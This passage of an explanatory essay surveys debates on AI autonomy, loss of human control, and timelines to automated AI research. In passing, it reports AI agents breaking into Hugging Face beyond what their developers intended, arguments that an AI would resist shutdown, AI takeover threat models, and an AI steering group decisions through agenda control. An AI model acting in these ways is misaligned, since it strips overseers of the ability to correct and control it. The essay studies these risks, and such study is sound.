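Feng and colleagues grade autonomy on a five-level scale and treat it as a design decision separate from capability, so in their view no level of ability makes an AI autonomous by itself. This is partly true by definition, since they define autonomy as how far an agent is *designed* to act without its user. The definition leaves out any independence an agent takes beyond what its developers grant. The agents that reached Hugging Face acted far more independently than their developers intended, and an agent's designed level can't be used to predict that.

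The scale also allows the user to be another AI, so a low score does not establish that people are in control. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot becomes that agent's user. In a long chain of agents, each could ask its user for approval at every step and receive a low autonomy score, even though no person took part after the first request.

Practical demands also limit the choice of autonomy level. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and that it has to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. Frequent approvals also take up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. If an agent can do a day's work in ten minutes but stops 20 times for a person who takes five minutes to answer, the job takes nearly two hours, almost all of it waiting. Developers can still require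 the approvals, but they lose most of the speed that customers pay for.

### Rejecting the machine actor

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of a machine actor altogether. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which summarises an earlier version, says it is a mistake to credit machines with human-like goals, desires and motives of self-preservation, or to suppose that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. Tess Malone of Georgia Tech, in a summary of the article, draws the lesson that rules should be specific to each field, with doctors regulating medical AI, for example.

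The second criticism is the stronger one. Calculation alone cannot repair a power station, so an AI system that depends on people for electricity has a reason to keep them around. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by software alone, though a system with money or persuasive skill could get people to do its physical work. The first criticism does not address Aguirre's argument, which is that a machine would resist being switched off because of its assigned goal, even without human-like desires.

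### Losing control without a visible moment

If people decide how much power AI gets, they can also give it too much. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to describe how this could happen without anyone noticing.

A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever the others want. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a decisive coalition. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive, so this committee's minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

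They identify three ways for people to lose influence. The simplest is for people to drop out of the decision. If automation cuts the committee from five people to three, two of them are enough to decide. Another is for AI systems to become members, formally or in effect. If AI systems replace the five people one at a time, the ten minimal coalitions change as follows.

| AI members out of five | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
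|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement swaps one human for one AI, but the third shifts control from the humans to the AI systems. Until then, the humans can decide anything if they agree among themselves. Afterward, they need the support of at least one AI, while the AI systems together can decide anything without them. The members might not notice the change, because the third AI could vote exactly as the human it replaced would have.

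The remaining way is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options. Suppose three people must choose between plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a different majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If an AI secretary puts B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, the final winner is B, and if it starts with A against B, the final winner is C. The secretary can produce any of the three results even though humans cast every vote. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three ways, because people never learn about the options that an AI has left out.

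In the model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If all five members of the committee always followed the same AI adviser, the adviser alone would be that coalition. But as stated, the condition also fits a jury that must be unanimous, where the only decisive group is all twelve jurors. So the end state is alarming only if the coalition contains no people, or too few.

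The mathematics also does not explain why the loss would be permanent. Boudreaux bases that conclusion on three practical claims: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive. These claims are plausible, but how well they hold depends on the institution. A city council could simply stop following an AI's advice after a year, but an air force that had trained no human pilots for 20 years could not simply stop relying on AI.

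Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to measure erosion but do not show how far it has gone. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A drop in overrides is ambiguous, because people override less both when they stop thinking and when the AI gets better. An auditor could distinguish these causes by planting bad recommendations and counting how many of them people catch.

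### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry from single decisions to all of society, calling it "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A strike works because the employer needs the workers back, so it loses its force if AI can do the work more cheaply, even though no AI has seized anything or aimed to.

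The different parts of society would also weaken one another. Companies that profit from automated labour could lobby for laws that favour it, while AI-written media made those laws popular. Voters who tried to reverse course would then face both economic and cultural opposition. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and worldwide. They add that it could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and might no longer be able to claim it.

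The argument assumes that AI replaces people in nearly everything that gives them bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to keep moving to tasks that AI does not yet do, and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. If they are right, people will remain necessary unless AI can also do the controlling.

People can also have influence without being useful. In many democracies, pensioners have a great deal of political power because they vote, although most of them neither work nor fight. Kulveit's side can reply that votes count only while officials, judges and police carry out the results, and these are currently people with a shared interest in keeping the system fair. It is unclear how long voting rights would survive if machines did these jobs under the direction of a few owners. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often less answerable to their citizens,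 which gives the worry some support, but Norway is an exception.

Both camps expect change to take years or decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives institutions time to notice problems and fix them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those same institutions would gradually stop needing people.

### Catastrophe without machine agency

Another argument is that AI could be dangerous without any agency of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI becomes an existential danger when a system combines advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what power over people would bring. But a person could supply the last two. An intelligence agency might have an AI that is very good at hacking and propaganda but has no aims. The agency's officers could choose the targets, decide when to hide, and use the system to take over a country.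 The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no goals. Its makers did the planning, which took years.

One could object that the officers and the AI together have all three properties, so the argument only moves agency elsewhere. But where agency lies matters in practice, because police can arrest officers, and officers have to communicate with one another, which leaves evidence for investigators to find. A person can also direct only so many systems at once. Officers who wanted to run ten thousand operations would have to leave more of the planning to the AI, and agency would gradually pass to it.

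If this is right, no threshold in agency separates safe systems from dangerous ones. There may well still be a threshold in capability, such as a level of hacking or weapons design at which a small group could overpower a state, and the people in that state would have good reason to care where it lies.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

An AI agent can go from nearly useless to dependable without any sudden change in the underlying model. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task in about 8% of attempts, because 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08. At 98% per step it finishes about 36% of the time, and at 99.8% about 90%. An employer who sees only finished tasks would see a dramatic change, even though the reliability of each step rose by less than five percentage points.

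The improvement is larger than the researcher's figures suggest. Going from 98% to 99.8% removes nine out of ten errors, which may take a lot of work. Error rates are a better guide here because halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing. That number is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, which gives about 14 steps at a 95% success rate, 34 at 98% and nearly 350 at 99.8%.

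The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects them. An agent that catches and repairs four out of five of its mistakes raises its effective reliability from 95% to 99% per step, and its chance of completing the 50-step task from 8% to about 61%. An agent can therefore gain more from learning to check its own work than from improving moderately at everything else.

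Researchers had a similar dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if it appeared only in larger models, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller ones. On some arithmetic tests, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring produced most of these jumps. The tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they rescored the answers by how close they were to correct, the scores improved smoothly. They also found that two harsh scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and they created apparent jumps in image models by deliberately choosing a harsh scoring method.

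This result weakens the claim that models acquire new abilities suddenly, and it suggests that a better measure can give advance warning of them. But it does not show that every jump is an illusion. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for a bank.

Employers often make all-or-nothing decisions too. A firm that requires 90% reliability before it lets an agent work unchecked changes nothing when the agent improves from 8% to 36%, but may reorganise a whole department soon after it reaches 90%. If many firms had the same standard, smooth technical progress would cause abrupt social change. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful products to arrive at very different times in different sectors, which would spread the change out.

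### A smooth curve and a point of no return

Even if every curve is smooth, people may still pass a point of no return. Imagine someone who can row at 5 kilometres an hour, drifting towards a waterfall on a river whose current rises steadily from 3 to 7 kilometres an hour. Nothing marks the place where the current reaches 5, but the rower can get back upstream only by turning round before it.

Smooth progress therefore does not rule out a threshold. The committee in the table has one at the third AI member, and the model in which each improvement leads to k more has one at k = 1. Whether AI crosses a threshold depends on whether it becomes harder to correct faster than people become better at correcting it. If people are ahead today and AI is ahead later, and the difference changes smoothly, the two must be equal at some moment. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still deny that AI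 will ever get ahead, because people can keep improving their methods of control.

The waterfall image also makes recovery look harder than it usually is. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. One company could lose control of one system in this sense and regain it within days, perhaps with outside help. The loss would be permanent only if outsiders couldn't help either, because they depended on the same system or it had spread too widely to remove.

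Institutions can measure movement toward AI autonomy even if they can't identify a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems for AI self-improvement, although they doubt that it will lead to superintelligence. Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to record who belongs to their decisive coalitions over time and policymakers to consider a minimum human share in high-stakes decisions. A committee with such a rule could stop adding AI members at two, while its human members could still outvote them.

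## The case that the crossing is at most a few years away

People who expect a crossing soon mostly mean the automation of AI research, which they think would set off an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, gives some of the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its main milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a stricter version of Cotra's parity point. A further milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, and so could automate all white-collar work.

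Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that helped make ChatGPT possible, and later led safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 but says he speaks only for himself. In a series of three lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of an AI takeover, by which he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He gave more exact numbers in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month.

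The other forecasters run AI companies. Clark's milestone is an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor, so a company could reach it without letting the system do so. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, that one generation of AI might soon build the next autonomously. In June he added that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far off, and by September he was warning that the danger could be six to twelve months away. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a goal rather than a forecast, and the automated researcher it describes would work under human supervision. OpenAI set the goal in October 2025, when Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company might totally fail to meet it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

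| Forecaster | Milestone | Probability and date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that automates all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence, much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 | Nobody slows down |
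| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% by November 2027 | Allows for some precautions |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor with no humans involved | About 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Amodei, in Lockwood | Current AI autonomously builds the next generation | Possibly 1–2 years from January 2026 | None stated |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 | Developers can keep human control |

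Christiano's 10% cannot be divided by his one-third to get the chance that superintelligence, once built, takes over, because only the one-third is conditional on nobody slowing down. He puts the risk over the next year at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) had given 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three. He calls all these numbers subjective and says he has no model behind them.

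The conditions also make the forecasts hard to test. Several of the forecasters are asking developers to slow down, and Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. That could take six to twelve months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If companies agreed and 2027 passed without incident, nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been right.

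### From coding to the whole research loop

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an earlier post from the AI Futures Project, lays out the stages of the argument for these dates. In its account, AI first fully automates coding, then has to learn to choose which experiments are worth running before it reaches superintelligence.

Automating coding requires a system that can handle every programming job in the company, including the vague ones, without an engineer stepping in. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate was 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings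 one by one until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, which took about two hours instead of two or three days. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76% may be too high, but a constant bias would not explain the rise.

OpenAI has also moved quickly, though its agents still need a lot of help. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took it to mean three days of research output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

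Research also requires what researchers call taste, the judgement to pick the problems that matter, know which results to trust and recognise a dead end. Models are already very good at running an experiment once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

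In a more open-ended project, Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

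The evidence on taste itself is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with what the human did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because the sample included only human mistakes, the 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between the two models is more informative, although it measures judgement about the next step in a session, not about what a team should work on next year.

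The biggest uncertainty is whether training can produce taste. Coding is relatively easy to train because a computer can run the program and check the result, but the value of a research idea may not be clear for months. In another interview, Patel asked Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research whether AI research is checkable enough for self-improvement to take off. Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that progress would keep speeding up even if models lacked taste, since people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. This may well be true, but AI research would then still depend on people, and the forecasters expect that dependence to end.

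Whether AI can drive its own improvement depends on the returns to research. Christiano calls the evidence on those returns very uncertain but thinks the feedback may be strong enough for explosive progress. If it is, he expects that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

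Holders of this view say that nobody has found a bottleneck, though they don't claim to have proved that none exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigators saw no sign of a significant bottleneck inside Anthropic. Anthropic says that every ability it can measure is still following the same upward curve, but admits that this could be an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. On the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate at a tenth of the final ceiling is still 90% of the original rate, so a curve that has not yet bent is little evidence of how far away the ceiling is. OpenAI is more cautious. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and says that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

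### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to estimate a date from this argument. Their main input was METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
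| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each extra point of measured capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

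The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on recent data about one company. If that data is misleading, those methods will all be wrong in the same direction. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3, and by the same reasoning AI's part in that would be only about 1.2.

The February date needs particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The filter therefore keeps a small set of runs that the forecasters had thought unlikely, and they do not yet know why the model was wrong. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. Some of the simpler methods may instead give dates that are too late, because they ignore the extra speed that further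 automation would bring.

### Disagreement among people who expect it soon

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Assuming nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report and now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a possibility. He also thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying much the same about their own progress.

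He is cautious partly because small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates. Suppose AI's contribution to research has to double five more times before it can replace the researchers. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches that point in July 2028, 20 months after November 2026. If each takes six months, it gets there in May 2029, and a few months of noisy data may not distinguish the two rates.

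Some people who take the risk as seriously as Anthropic does doubted the company's earlier forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it should have been more precise and is unlikely to come true. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% in 2026. Most people in AI safety still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

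In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and disputes the first stage of the argument. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and research work is often messier than that. If he is right, the forecasters have overestimated how close coding is to full automation, and the later stages would be delayed too.

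### The interests of insiders

Many of these forecasters have something to gain from predicting early dates. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its essay on self-improvement, according to Fortune (2026). Investors may well pay more for a company if they believe its product will soon do its researchers' jobs. The AI Futures Project has no AI model to sell, but one contributor to AI 2027 was at a venture capital firm that had invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Social ties can also influence forecasts. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. When people who know one another all move their forecasts earlier in the same month, it may be because they read the same report and talked about it.

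Commercial interest does not explain everything the insiders say. Anthropic's essay came with a call for an industry-wide pause, which would delay its own products. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. A cynic could answer that a pause hurts the leading companies less if it also stops their rivals from catching up. But that doesn't explain why Daniel Kokotajlo, who broke with OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project, is now among the most vocal supporters of a pause.

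The insiders can also point to their record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while almost everyone else had expected too little. Things the leaders said would happen in six months mostly took six to eighteen. If the same factor of one to three applied to Amodei's one to two years, the date would fall between early 2027 and early 2032, a range that includes both this camp's forecasts and some much later ones.

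Insiders' forecasts may also hold only at their own companies. In early 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months, and Fortune found that this had largely come true at Anthropic. This limitation matters less for the automation of AI research, because one leading company would be enough to cross the threshold.

Motives matter most where outsiders cannot check the evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data behind METR's findings, saying the data could help competitors speed up their own research. Cotra, who works at METR and shares the alarm, agrees that the debate urgently needs much more concrete and higher-quality evidence.

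## The case that it is decades away or may never come

Most forecasts from 2018 put human-level AI much later than today's forecasts do. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) lists four 2018 estimates from well-known researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put a 50% chance on 2029, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said 50 to 70 years. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said 50 to 100 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said about 180 years, or close to the year 2200.

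LeCun and Brooks are still sceptics, but their recent statements are less specific. Asked in 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, LeCun said "possibly not" in his lifetime (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). He was 65, so his answer allows for its arrival in only 20 or 30 years. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with LeCun and Manyika, he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still holds that no robot before 2050 will have any real idea of its own existence, or understand people as a six-year-old does. That is only a lower bound, so such a robot could arrive soon after 2050 or much later.

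### A missing architecture

LeCun argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, lack a world model, that intelligence requires one, and that making LLMs bigger will not supply it. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system that has one can plan in an unfamiliar situation by searching for a series of actions that leads to its goal. People do this when they work out that they have to tilt a sofa to get it through an unfamiliar doorway. LeCun's list of missing abilities, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, also includes memory and reasoning.

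An LLM learns by predicting the next word. This works because the number of possible words is finite, so the model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, where most of the detail is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a simplified description of a scene and makes its predictions within that description. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking any molecules. One difficulty is that JEPA can learn to describe every scene in the same way, which makes its predictions always correct but useless.

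In July 2026 LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). This is weak evidence that AI needs video, because children who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. His comparison with driving is better. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while AI has not learned to drive by imitating millions of hours of human driving. People learn far more from each hour, although a company that can afford millions of hours of data may not need its AI to learn as efficiently.

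LeCun still holds this view. Brown University (2026) reports that he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in September he told students in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to it. Like the company heads who predict early dates, he has a commercial interest, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1 billion to build world models.

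### What happened to the predicted barriers

In October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI could not do significant jobs until it was 100 times more reliable, could keep learning from experience, or had undergone some other major design change (Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that month that agents would take about a decade to work. When Patel asked what the bottleneck was, Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, 2025). He called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions (Fortune, 2025).

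Two months later Karpathy tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Decoder reported that he was soon writing most of his code by describing it in English. Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that many programmers trusted with a large project, was the main cause of the wider change in mood. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or world models. Larger models and more training had simply made mistakes rare enough for long tasks to succeed.

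This counts against any argument that agents cannot be useful until researchers supply a particular missing part. But Karpathy had changed his mind only about how useful agents are to programmers, and had not given a new date for AGI. Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that in October Karpathy had used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern you would hire. Three months later he still advised programmers to watch the models "like a hawk", because they build on wrong assumptions, do not ask for clarification, and may write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do.

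AI has since also settled famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun's argument is compatible with this, because he treats programs and proofs, which a computer can check, as a special case. In other fields, people usually have to judge the answers, and no company can pay experts to cover endless unusual questions. But the exception is no longer small, because mathematics and software make up a large part of intellectual work.

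A more serious problem for LeCun's case is that AI could cross the threshold soon even if he is right about LLMs. If LLM agents become good enough at AI research, they could find the missing architecture themselves. He can reply that choosing a research direction is the kind of work that a computer cannot check. Even then, his argument does not establish how long people will take to find a better design, and he is already working on one.

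### Reliability

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, argues that AI is still far from expert standards on many tasks. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes him calling the idea that AI has already passed the singularity "laughable". He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases.

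Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains that an LLM learns which words are likely to come next, so it produces something that sounds like an answer. When he first asked ChatGPT for programming help, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. He acknowledges real progress in coding assistants and expects the remedy to come from building checks around the models. Similar checks could help with legal briefs, where a single invented case can ruin otherwise excellent work. Software can look up every citation in a database, but checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder.

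Repeated attempts don't fix every failure. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that when a model's average success rate on a set of tasks is 50%, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Suppose the model has an even chance on each task in the middle group and gets five attempts, with someone to pick out the successes. Its overall success rate rises only to about 66%, because it still fails every task in the last group. An employer would still need people for those tasks, at least until a better model arrived.

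AI's abilities are also uneven. In July 2026, the best model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI, a test of how well systems learn new skills from visual puzzles, while people usually score close to 100%. But low scores on such puzzles have not lasted. Schneider notes that GPT-4o scored below 10% on the ARC challenge and that later reasoning models did much better.

Marcus's criticism is a good argument against the claim that AGI has arrived. It is a much weaker argument that AGI is decades away, because it describes what AI cannot do now and does not show how long the remaining improvements will take.

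### Goals that nobody assigned

If the threshold is an AI system forming its own end goals, today's systems may not be approaching it. LeCun said the agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In this view, greater capability makes an AI system better at reaching goals that people set. LeCun's own design, in which a system uses a world model to plan towards a result, would not necessarily change that, because a person can specify the result.

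Brooks says today's AI systems also lack what he calls an ongoing existence. Every day is a repeat of the last for them, he says, and he does not expect any AI system to have even a mouse's kind of continuing life before 2030. Some agents have partly overcome this barrier. Schneider describes agents that store their experiences and rewrite their own instructions, but their underlying model stays the same because changing it continuously is still an unsolved problem.

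The weakness of LeCun's reply is that an assigned goal can lead to actions nobody assigned, such as the break-in. Aguirre's argument about resisting shutdown also requires only an assigned goal, so people could lose control of AI even if it never forms its own end goals.

### How long technology takes to spread

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasters confuse processes that move at different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype about it can spread in months. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles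 in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

Those cars still need people. Remote staff can tell them to ignore a broken traffic light, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in December 2025, cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff could not keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions.

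When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people make this mistake about every technology. History makes slow adoption a reasonable starting assumption, but there are exceptions. LeCun recalls that within 18 months of the first papers on deep learning for speech recognition, practically every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network. Software can spread quickly when it replaces one part of a product that people already use. AI companies can also adopt their own models quickly, so Brooks's time scales are weak evidence of when AI research might be automated.

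Brooks has graded his predictions every January since making them in 2018, and plans to continue until 2050. He thinks they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly optimistic. He correctly expected the next big thing in AI to arrive between 2023 and 2027, but had no idea it would be LLMs. Many of his predictions say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. These count as correct even if it happens much later or never, so they are better evidence against early dates than for any particular late one.

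His new predictions bear on whether AI could do without human labour. He expects robot hands in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoid robots to remain too dangerous for people to stand near unless engineers invent new mechanical systems.

### If every human died

The case for long timelines looks strongest for the last of the five thresholds, survival without people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about when AI could sustain and expand its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks the chance is below 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

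Cotra and Lee disagree much less about AI's mental abilities than about robots. Cotra recalls Lee saying that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he doubts that it would have enough good robots by then. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can work for decades with the right inputs, while a robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Once a fully capable prototype exists, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

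Cotra replied that manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that poor "brains" are the main reason these robots are not very useful. If so, better AI would make existing bodies more useful. She asked whether people should extrapolate production once it doubles every year, as they do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but said that durability improves less predictably. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and the time needed to reach 99.99% proved very hard to forecast.

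If the number of useful robots started at 10,000 and doubled every year, it would reach 10 million in ten years and 100 million in about 13. Brooks considers the growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, 38% a year for eight years, surprisingly fast for a complex technology. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 21 years to become 10 million. Cotra's date therefore requires exceptional growth, a need for fewer robots, or another route to self-sufficiency.

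#### Unwritten knowledge and the last 1%

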